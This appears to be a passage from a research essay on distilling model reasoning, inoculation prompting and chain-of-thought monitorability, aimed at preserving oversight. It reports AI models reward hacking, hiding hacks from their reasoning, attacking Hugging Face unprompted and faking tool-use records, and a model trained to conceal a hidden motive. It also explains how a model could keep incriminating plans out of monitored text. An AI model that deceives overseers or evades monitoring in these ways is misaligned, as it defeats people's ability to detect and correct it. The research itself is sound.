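Recontextualisation deliberately uses distillation to strengthen good behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may sometimes cheat by writing code that recognises the tests. To discourage this, a developer can collect the model's answers under a prompt that forbids cheating (the teacher's context), then train the model to give the same answers under a prompt that allows it (the student's context).

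The student thus practises behaving well even when its prompt permits it to misbehave. If a cheating answer still earns a reward, the student learns to associate cheating with having permission. Azarbal and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, report that it reduced flattery, lying to users and cheating on faulty tests, without any improvement to the reward signal. However, the student also learns to disregard part of its prompt, which could make it worse at following instructions the developer does mean.

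Inoculation prompting, a related method, leaves the bad answers in the training data and adds a prompt that asks for or excuses them. This is meant to make the model associate the bad answers with the prompt and behave well without the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes both its own method and inoculation as ways to change which prompts a model associates with a behaviour.

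Some prompts can often still bring out the fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that sometimes claimed to be Adolf Hitler after fine-tuning. Models trained with one inoculation prompt never made the claim without a system prompt, but made it 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. Without a system prompt, they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation, but their rate rose to 13% with some other prompts. In models trained with a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to adopt the character of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant significantly increased misaligned answers.

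A model can also learn the wording of such a prompt instead of its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark situations in which bad behaviour was acceptable. On the main test, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned "quarantine". Prompts that negated the original message often caused the bad behaviour too.

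Searching for prompts that resemble the original in wording or meaning is an unreliable way to find these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by wording, meaning and the internal activations they produced in Qwen2.5 models. Similarity in activations best predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back.

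## Does compiling deliberation cost us reasoning that people can inspect?

A developer who can't count on a student to inherit its teacher's conduct has to watch the student itself. With reasoning models, much of that watching consists of reading what the model writes before it answers, and compilation can remove that text. The argument that this is a real loss has four steps:

1. Written reasoning shows overseers how a model reached its answer.
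2. It shows them most when the model can't solve the task without writing.
3. Compilation removes the text and, where it works, the need for it.
4. Overseers therefore lose evidence about the model.

### What overseers learn from the text

Monitorability covers more than written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Written reasoning is useful because it often explains an action that would look ordinary in a log.

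Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a payment and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Without that sentence, the transfer might look like a normal purchase. Models have also written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training reward. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads this text and flags suspicious passages, so the developer can block the response or investigate.

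OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs in almost every setting. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also validates its tests by showing that they can identify simple models deliberately trained to reason obscurely.

Readable reasoning also helps people investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on an outside investigation, agreed. He added that the models had faked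 records of their own tool use, which makes a log of actions less trustworthy (*Astra is hard to monitor*).

### Writing from need and writing from habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's thinking may appear in its text. If a task is hard enough, the model has to write its reasoning out because the text is its working memory. On easier tasks, it may still do so because training has given it that tendency.

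Suppose a model handles refunds for a shoe shop. It can work out in one pass that a pair bought twenty days ago falls within a thirty-day limit, so any reasoning it writes first may have no bearing on the answer. But moving money out of the shop's account for months without the accountant noticing takes a plan with many dependent steps, and a Transformer can't carry out a long plan without passing some of it through text. Further training could easily change whether the model writes out reasoning it doesn't need, but the model will still need text for tasks with more dependent steps than its layers can handle in one pass.

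A model's need to reason in text ensures only that some of its reasoning appears there. The essay on Astra compares the text to the notebook of a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read it. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs, but leaves out any plans for the revolution. Similarly, a model could write down the hard but innocent parts of a task and keep the incriminating part in its activations, if that part is short.

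Some harmful acts also take little thought. An agent with access to a company's database can delete it with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to involve long planning, but they call it an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for long, covert schemes and weak for quick mistakes or impulsive damage.

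### How complete was the record?

A model's written reasoning has never been a full account of how it decides. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw models follow a planted hint but give other reasons for their answers, and Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the model had written anything.

Google has measured how often a model's reasoning fails to mention reward hacking, in which the model earns its training reward through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. They come from a small training run, separate from any production model, that put training pressure on the reasoning text itself. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about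 hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

A record with gaps is still worth a good deal. Let p be the share of answers that involve a hack and u the share of hacks that leave no trace in the text. If an innocent answer never mentions a hack, the chance that an answer with a clean transcript hides one is:

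P(hack | clean) = p·u / (p·u + 1 − p)

With p at 1%, the chance falls to 0.11% when u is 11.2%, and to 0.37% when u is 36.4%. With no transcript, it stays at 1%. Compilation therefore takes away less when the transcript has gaps, but even the damaged record in Google's run would cut an overseer's uncertainty by nearly two-thirds.

The usual tests may also understate faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. As Korbak and colleagues point out, most of them use simple questions and don't separate reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it only tends to write down. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its failure to mention the hint is poor evidence about how faithful its reasoning would be on a task that takes pages of planning.

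Distillation can make written reasoning less informative without removing any of it. Korbak and colleagues think reasoning is informative partly because reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and not the reasoning text. A student model that learns to write out its teacher's solutions is instead trained on every word of the reasoning. The medical student models that Jiang and colleagues trained gave more right answers but also wrote more false steps. An overseer would have read fluent explanations that were a worse guide to how the models chose their answers. Google's result is a warning about a different pressure, a reward that discouraged certain thoughts, and it doesn't show that ordinary imitation hides misconduct.

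### Does compilation remove the need to write?

Iterated amplification and System 2 distillation both remove the written reasoning by design when they train a model to answer directly. Removing the model's need for that reasoning is harder. The student that scored 7.1% on school maths still needed its steps, so a developer who wanted correct answers would have to let it write them, and an overseer could then read them. Deng's models can multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. If asked to show its working, such a model might do so, but out of habit, and its answer could come from a different process. Successful compilation therefore makes any reasoning a model still writes less reliable as evidence of how it reached its answer.

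Models are also coming to need written reasoning less, even when no one compiles their deliberation. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how training and architecture affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning, which the study uses as proxies for monitorability. Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write in it.

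Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If the four tokens in a passage had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

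It makes sense that prediction and direct answers improve together. To predict what follows "47 × 86 =" in a textbook, a model has to produce 4,042 without writing out any steps. Writers often work something out and print only the result, so pretraining on their text is in effect a very large, unplanned version of System 2 distillation, with human authors as the teachers.

OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover has asked every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

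Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December by testing leading models before release and tracking the properties that make monitoring possible. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters in practice because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so they depend on catching them when they don't.

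All this weakens the case against distillation in particular, because each better base model needs less visible reasoning even if developers never distill any. Distillation adds to that trend, and it can remove the need for visible reasoning on a chosen task sooner than pretraining would have.

### Is shorter reasoning just as revealing?

A model that writes less may still include everything an overseer wants to see. For example, the overseer loses nothing useful when a student model stops checking for a third time that 47 × 86 is 4,042.

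The available evidence mostly suggests that shortening a model's reasoning makes it harder to monitor. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, models that thought for longer tended to be more monitorable. A smaller model that thought for longer could also match a larger one that thought briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. Distillation makes the opposite trade, saving computing on each question but removing written reasoning that people could inspect. According to the essay on Astra, that model's main advantage over a monitor in ordinary conditions was that it wrote fewer tokens, although its reasoning remained almost perfectly revealing on some tests.

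Comparisons between models can mislead, because harder tasks lead models to write more and also force them to do more of their reasoning in text. Compressing one model's reasoning is a more direct test. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) tested a remedy on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and compression was one of the three ways this had happened.

Training for brevity is likely to remove sentences regardless of whether an overseer would want them. A teacher told to be concise will discourage a repeated check, and perhaps also an aside such as "the tests only cover two inputs", which contributes nothing to the answer but would interest a monitor a great deal. Korbak and colleagues mention length penalties among the kinds of training that could lead a model to skip important steps.

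### The teacher's transcripts, and the routine work

The deliberation used to train a compiled model exists as text, which the developer can keep. In some respects this is better than monitoring. For example, a bank that distils a panel of model calls into a single fraud check could read the panel's reasoning and correct a bad criterion there before the check refuses any customers.

However, these transcripts record the teacher's reasoning. The student may have reached the same answers by another route, as Christiano and colleagues expected, or by a shortcut that happens to work on the training questions. The transcripts also cover only those questions. If a customer asks why the bank refused a particular payment, the developer has reasoning about similar payments but not that one. Running the panel on that payment would show the panel's reasoning, which could differ from the student's.

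A second reply to the argument is that much of what developers compile is routine. Nobody needs to inspect how a model recognised a line of Japanese, and anyone can check a sum with a calculator. For tasks like these, people can judge the answer without reading the reasoning, so overseers could spend that time on something else.

The loss of written reasoning is harder to dismiss when the model is a judge. Meta's student judge was more accurate than Branch-Solve-Merge, but it gave only verdicts, without the written comparisons. If those verdicts are used to train another model, an error in the judge's criteria could spread through thousands of training examples, with no written criteria to check.

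### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, a version of this argument became public over a technique unrelated to distillation. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a method OpenAI had used to improve its forthcoming model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The method was recurrent depth, the reuse of layers described earlier. The report said that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside and outside OpenAI were concerned that developers might take the technique further.

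Many people reacted to the worst interpretation of the report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, connected the report to the Hugging Face attack, which better monitoring might have prevented. Greenblatt wrote that it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", though he noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. He was more worried that OpenAI or others would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations.

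Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of the computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model.

That is a small change compared with the effect of writing. Doubling the depth of a 48-layer model adds 48 dependent steps per token, while letting it write 1,000 tokens adds about 48,000 before its answer. A model with twice the depth still has to write to do any long computation. One commentator, xuan, had argued along these lines before the figure came out, and said that something like 100 passes' worth of computation per token would be a reason to reconsider.

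Several critics became less worried when they heard the details. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first said "very bad if true" and then called the clarification great news. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about twice as many effective layers, but thought the risk of sliding towards many more loops was very bad. Kahn found that several other experts agreed and were more worried about the precedent than about the model itself.

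In the same reply, Pachocki said that monitoring was trending in a bad direction, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. He explained this position at more length a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). A commentary with the same title (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the declining effectiveness of chain-of-thought monitoring among its main points. The essay on Astra gives three reasons from Pachocki. Models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning.

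OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI attributes this to greater capability, but the essay on Astra argues that the drop is too large for that. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to manage problems of five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate, which may be inflated, was thirty minutes. If OpenAI is right, that is arguably worse, because developers can undo a training mistake, but they are all trying to make their models more capable.

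The critics and OpenAI's staff asked for much the same things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability with technical specifications. Adler wanted companies to jointly rule out the most dangerous forms of training. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the panic rested on a false claim, concluded that the law should allow independent experts to examine developers' architectures and report to the government and the public. Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors or government agencies. OpenAI also said in Astra's system card that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but did not name the limit.

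Much of this had already been written down. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and Greenblatt were among the roughly forty researchers who signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also suggested that developers record in the system card any decision to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations by the time the model goes on the market.

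Some people doubted that written reasoning was worth defending as a principle. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too fragile to be an acceptable backstop for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that expecting a useful tool to fail eventually is a poor reason to break it early, especially with no replacement ready. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) treat the question as one of accountability and argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it.

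The LOTUS experiments suggest that each extra loop of recurrent depth raises the limit on how much deliberation distillation could move out of the text.

### Which kinds of compilation lose most?

The loss depends on what the overseer could have read before, and on whether anything else could take its place.

| What training removes | What an overseer can no longer read | What is left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
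| A fixed prompt | The rules, in the model's context | The prompt, in the developer's files | Small |
| A document | The passage behind an answer | The document | Small to moderate |
| The working for a sum | The steps | An answer that anyone can check | Small |
| Repeated checks in long reasoning | Second thoughts and asides | The shorter reasoning | Uncertain |
| A panel of calls that makes a judgement | The criteria and how each was applied | A verdict, and transcripts of other cases | Moderate to large |
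| The chain of thought on a hard task | The plan | An answer that may be hard to check | Largest |

A prompt is the same for every question, so a developer who keeps a copy still knows what the student was meant to learn. But after distillation, the developer can no longer read the rules the student actually follows, or delete one. This matters more for a character than for a returns policy, because distillation can hide a malicious character that would be obvious in a prompt. Some of the loss is avoidable, since a student trained by deliberative alignment writes the relevant rule in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

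Compiling deliberation loses the most on hard tasks whose answers nobody can easily check, such as planning a company's network or advising on a transit system. On these tasks, the reasoning is often the main evidence an overseer has, and it is informative because the model could not have done the task without it. These tasks are also the hardest to compile, because long chains of dependent steps don't fit into a fixed number of layers. For now, this keeps much of the reasoning that overseers most need visible. As models get better at answering directly, less of it stays visible, starting with tasks that would take a person half an hour, which is long enough to plan something an overseer would want to know about.

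## How can a compiled model still be checked?

A developer who has compiled a model's deliberation still has the training data, the scaffold and the student itself, and each can supply some of the evidence that the missing reasoning used to provide. When the bank distils a panel of model calls into a single fraud check, for example, the student reads a payment and replies only "allow" or "refuse".

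### Going back to the training data

The bank should read the panel's transcripts for bad criteria. It should also keep the cases its filter rejects, because a filter can remove nearly every example of one kind without anyone noticing.

Training data can explain behaviour that is puzzling from a model's outputs alone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced this to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

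One experiment shows how much an investigator can depend on the training data. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. In earlier work, AI agents trying to find the hidden motive succeeded with an interpretability tool trained on text that included those documents, and failed when the tool's training text left them out.

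Even a clean archive shows only where the student's training targets came from. It doesn't show how the student now computes its answers or what else it learned from the teacher.

### Running the scaffold again on a sample

The bank can also pick live payments at random, run the full panel on them after the student has decided, and count the disagreements. If the two disagree on a share p of all payments, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n of them is:

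(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample of 300 with no disagreements therefore puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments.

This check takes little compute. Meta's judging procedure generates a little over 2,000 tokens per question, so rerunning it on one question in a hundred would add about 21 tokens per question on average. The student and its checks together would generate only about 1% as many tokens as running the procedure on every question.

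The result does not show how the model handles rare inputs that the sample missed. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including even one case. A bank that handles a million payments a month would make the mistake about 100 times a month. A thief who found such a payment would also send it repeatedly, so the fault could occur more often than it did in past payments.

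Rare decisions need their own sample. If the student refuses 1% of payments, 300 random payments will include about three refusals. Even if the panel agrees with all three, the true rate of disagreement on refusals could be as high as 63%. The bank should sample 300 refusals separately.

When the student and the procedure disagree, the student may be right. On MT-bench, Meta's student judge agreed with people 7.9 percentage points more often than the procedure did, so the two must have differed on at least 7.9% of cases. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain at least about 24 disagreements, and somebody has to read them to see which was right. The panel may also give different answers on the same payment, so the bank should run it twice on each sampled payment to learn how much disagreement to expect.

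Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right. The student that learned to label languages from a teacher with two wrong labels would pass this check perfectly.

### Asking the student why

When the student refuses a payment, the bank can ask it for the reason. The student only has to generate a short answer, which the customer can read. But the student wrote no reasoning when it decided, so the explanation is new text and may come from a different process than the decision did.

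*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls such explanations "questionably faithful", partly because models can give coherent but misleading accounts, for instance to please the user, and partly because asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. The bank can avoid the second problem by asking only after the student has answered.

An explanation can also be correct by luck. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the report and the behaviour share a cause inside the model. Suppose the student reports that it refused a payment because the payment was sent at 3 a.m. If the student does tend to refuse payments sent at night, the report is faithful. But the student may be repeating common fraud advice from its original training, in which case the report isn't grounded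 and could become false when the student's behaviour changes.

The experiments behind this distinction show that a model's skill at a task and its knowledge of how it decides can improve at different rates. Between two points in one model's training, its score on a decision task rose moderately, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its self-reports rose sharply, to 0.83, without any training in self-report. A developer who looked only at the decisions would have seen two fairly similar models. Of the Qwen3 models tested, only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to recover its initial, moderate faithfulness, so small students may be the worst at explaining themselves.

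Training can improve a model's reports about its own internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives evidence, on three types of question, that models trained to give such reports draw on access to their internals that an outsider lacks. The danger is that a model may learn to report an internal signal correctly without using it, for example by estimating from the text how active a neuron probably is. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this causal bypass. In that paper, training that intervened on the signals made the reports depend on them more.

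Explanations are most useful when the bank can test them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict how they would behave if the input were different, and finds that these predictions keep up with the model as its behaviour changes, even though the training examples aren't updated. If the student's explanation for refusing a payment is the amount, the bank can change only the amount and run the payment again. A student that answers in four tokens can process hundreds of altered payments with less compute than one run of the panel. The bank should also test irrelevant changes, because an answer that flips when a letter in the payee's name is capitalised would probably flip after any edit.

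### Reading the reasoning from the activations

If the student works through intermediate steps internally, some of them may be readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for such steps in models trained with Coconut and CODI, which replace written steps with vectors. They converted each vector into the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled, then searched those tokens for a valid solution.

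One problem concerns Carmen, who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In one model, 30, 40 and 70 each appeared as the top token of a different vector, in that order. The search gave these results on school maths for the four models, counting numbers in the question as available to the model:

| What the search looked for | Share of problems where it was found |
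|---|---|
| A valid solution, when the model answered correctly | 65% to 93% |
| A valid solution, when the model answered wrongly | 24% to 36% |
| Solutions to other problems (best of five) | 2% to 8% |

The last row shows that the search doesn't find a solution in every case. But three of the four models stored mainly the results of steps, and when the search could not use numbers from the question, it found a full solution for only 8% to 17% of those models' correct answers.

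A developer usually won't have a worked solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method. It derives a candidate step from the vectors, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the vector's top number changes to match. In a test on 460 problems, it recovered a complete solution for 93% of the small Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass this check for at least one of three changes, and for 67% when each had to pass for all three. It succeeded much less often on wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find a solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

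These models had at most about a billion weights and had learned from written solutions, which probably made their vectors easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also say that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the vectors, so reading them would have explained little about those answers.

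*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds a reason for caution, finding that patterns earlier researchers took for reasoning in the vectors also appeared in comparable models that pass along no such vectors, and even in untrained ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that a simple linear formula can rebuild the written steps from the vectors, and that adjusting the vectors along the directions it identifies improves the model's answers. This is better evidence than a pattern alone because it shows that the vectors affect the answers.

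A student that answers directly has no extra vectors, so the developer has to read its ordinary layers. Bai and colleagues did this by hand for a two-layer model that multiplies. For large models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced a "lens" that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each layer, including steps of reasoning that never reach its output. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that finds intermediate steps more reliably.

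Other tools translate activations into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On another kind of secret, the oracle led by only 59% to 52%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, which gives an overseer no information beyond the text itself.

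A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, needs no questions with known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average error:

L = E ‖ h − AR(z) ‖²

The finished tools' rebuilt activations, AR(z), recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, the explanation included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt the activation and fed the difference back into Claude, which then switched its rhyme about half the time.

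Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of the tool on the Haiku model with the hidden motive. Agents with the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The tool helped, but agents using it still missed the motive at least 85% of the time.

The explanations often contain invented details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could test accuracy only on claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model was thinking.

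Another obstacle is that the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If it generated 250 for each of the four tokens in the student judge's verdict, the total would be 1,000 tokens, about half of what the original procedure generated. Reading every decision this way would use up much of the computation that distillation saves, so the tool is better suited to a sample or an investigation than to constant monitoring.

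Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) cites the decline of readable reasoning as one reason and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models do. Lindsey also says that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

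### Compiling only the routine work

The bank could compile only the ordinary payments, so that its student decides those directly and passes the rest to a model that writes out its reasoning. *ADaPT* (2026) describes three ways to arrange this: a separate program that estimates how hard each question is, a switch in the prompt, or a model that learns when to reason.

*AdaThinking-E* (2026) trains a model in two stages. The model first learns to answer any question either directly or with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to use each. The first token of the response selects the mode, so the method gives that token its own training signal and trains the remaining tokens on the quality of the answer.

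Another approach gives a correct direct answer a higher reward than a correct reasoned one. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.8, and wrong answers get 0. If the model is right 95% of the time with reasoning, its average reward is 0.76, so answering directly gets a higher reward whenever direct accuracy is above 76%. Training can therefore favor direct answers that are up to 19 percentage points less accurate. The developer controls how large this loss can be by choosing the size of the bonus.

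Models can also earn the higher reward for the direct mode by selecting it and then reasoning inside the answer, as *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes. A limit on the length of direct answers can stop this, but a limit low enough to prevent reasoning on simple questions would cut off legitimate answers to complex ones. The paper proposes setting a separate limit for each question, based on the length of the final solution that the model writes after reasoning.

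The saving depends on the share r of questions that get written reasoning:

average cost = r · c_written + (1 − r) · c_direct

At the Fable 5.2 price, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost 8 cents and a ten-token direct answer costs 0.04 cents. If one question in ten gets written reasoning, the average is about 0.84 cents per question, roughly a tenth of the cost of reasoning about everything. Training on both length and accuracy creates a problem, though, because a reward for brevity that suits the direct answers also shortens the reasoning on hard questions. *ADaPT* identifies this as a basic weakness of these methods.

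None of these rewards includes the value of a readable record, so a model that can settle a large payment correctly in one pass will learn to do so, even if the bank wants to see its reasons. The bank has to set its own rule for when reasons are required, for example by sending every payment above $10,000 to the original panel. The panel is a better choice than the student's own reasoning mode because a student that can already decide directly may write reasons that don't affect its decision.

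Routing by uncertainty catches cases where the student's confidence is low but misses those where it is confidently wrong. For example, the confidence switch that Zheng and colleagues used recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to an irrelevant adapter. A rule based on stakes doesn't depend on the student's confidence, but a thief who knows the limit can split one large payment into several small ones, so the bank would also have to apply the limit to a customer's total.
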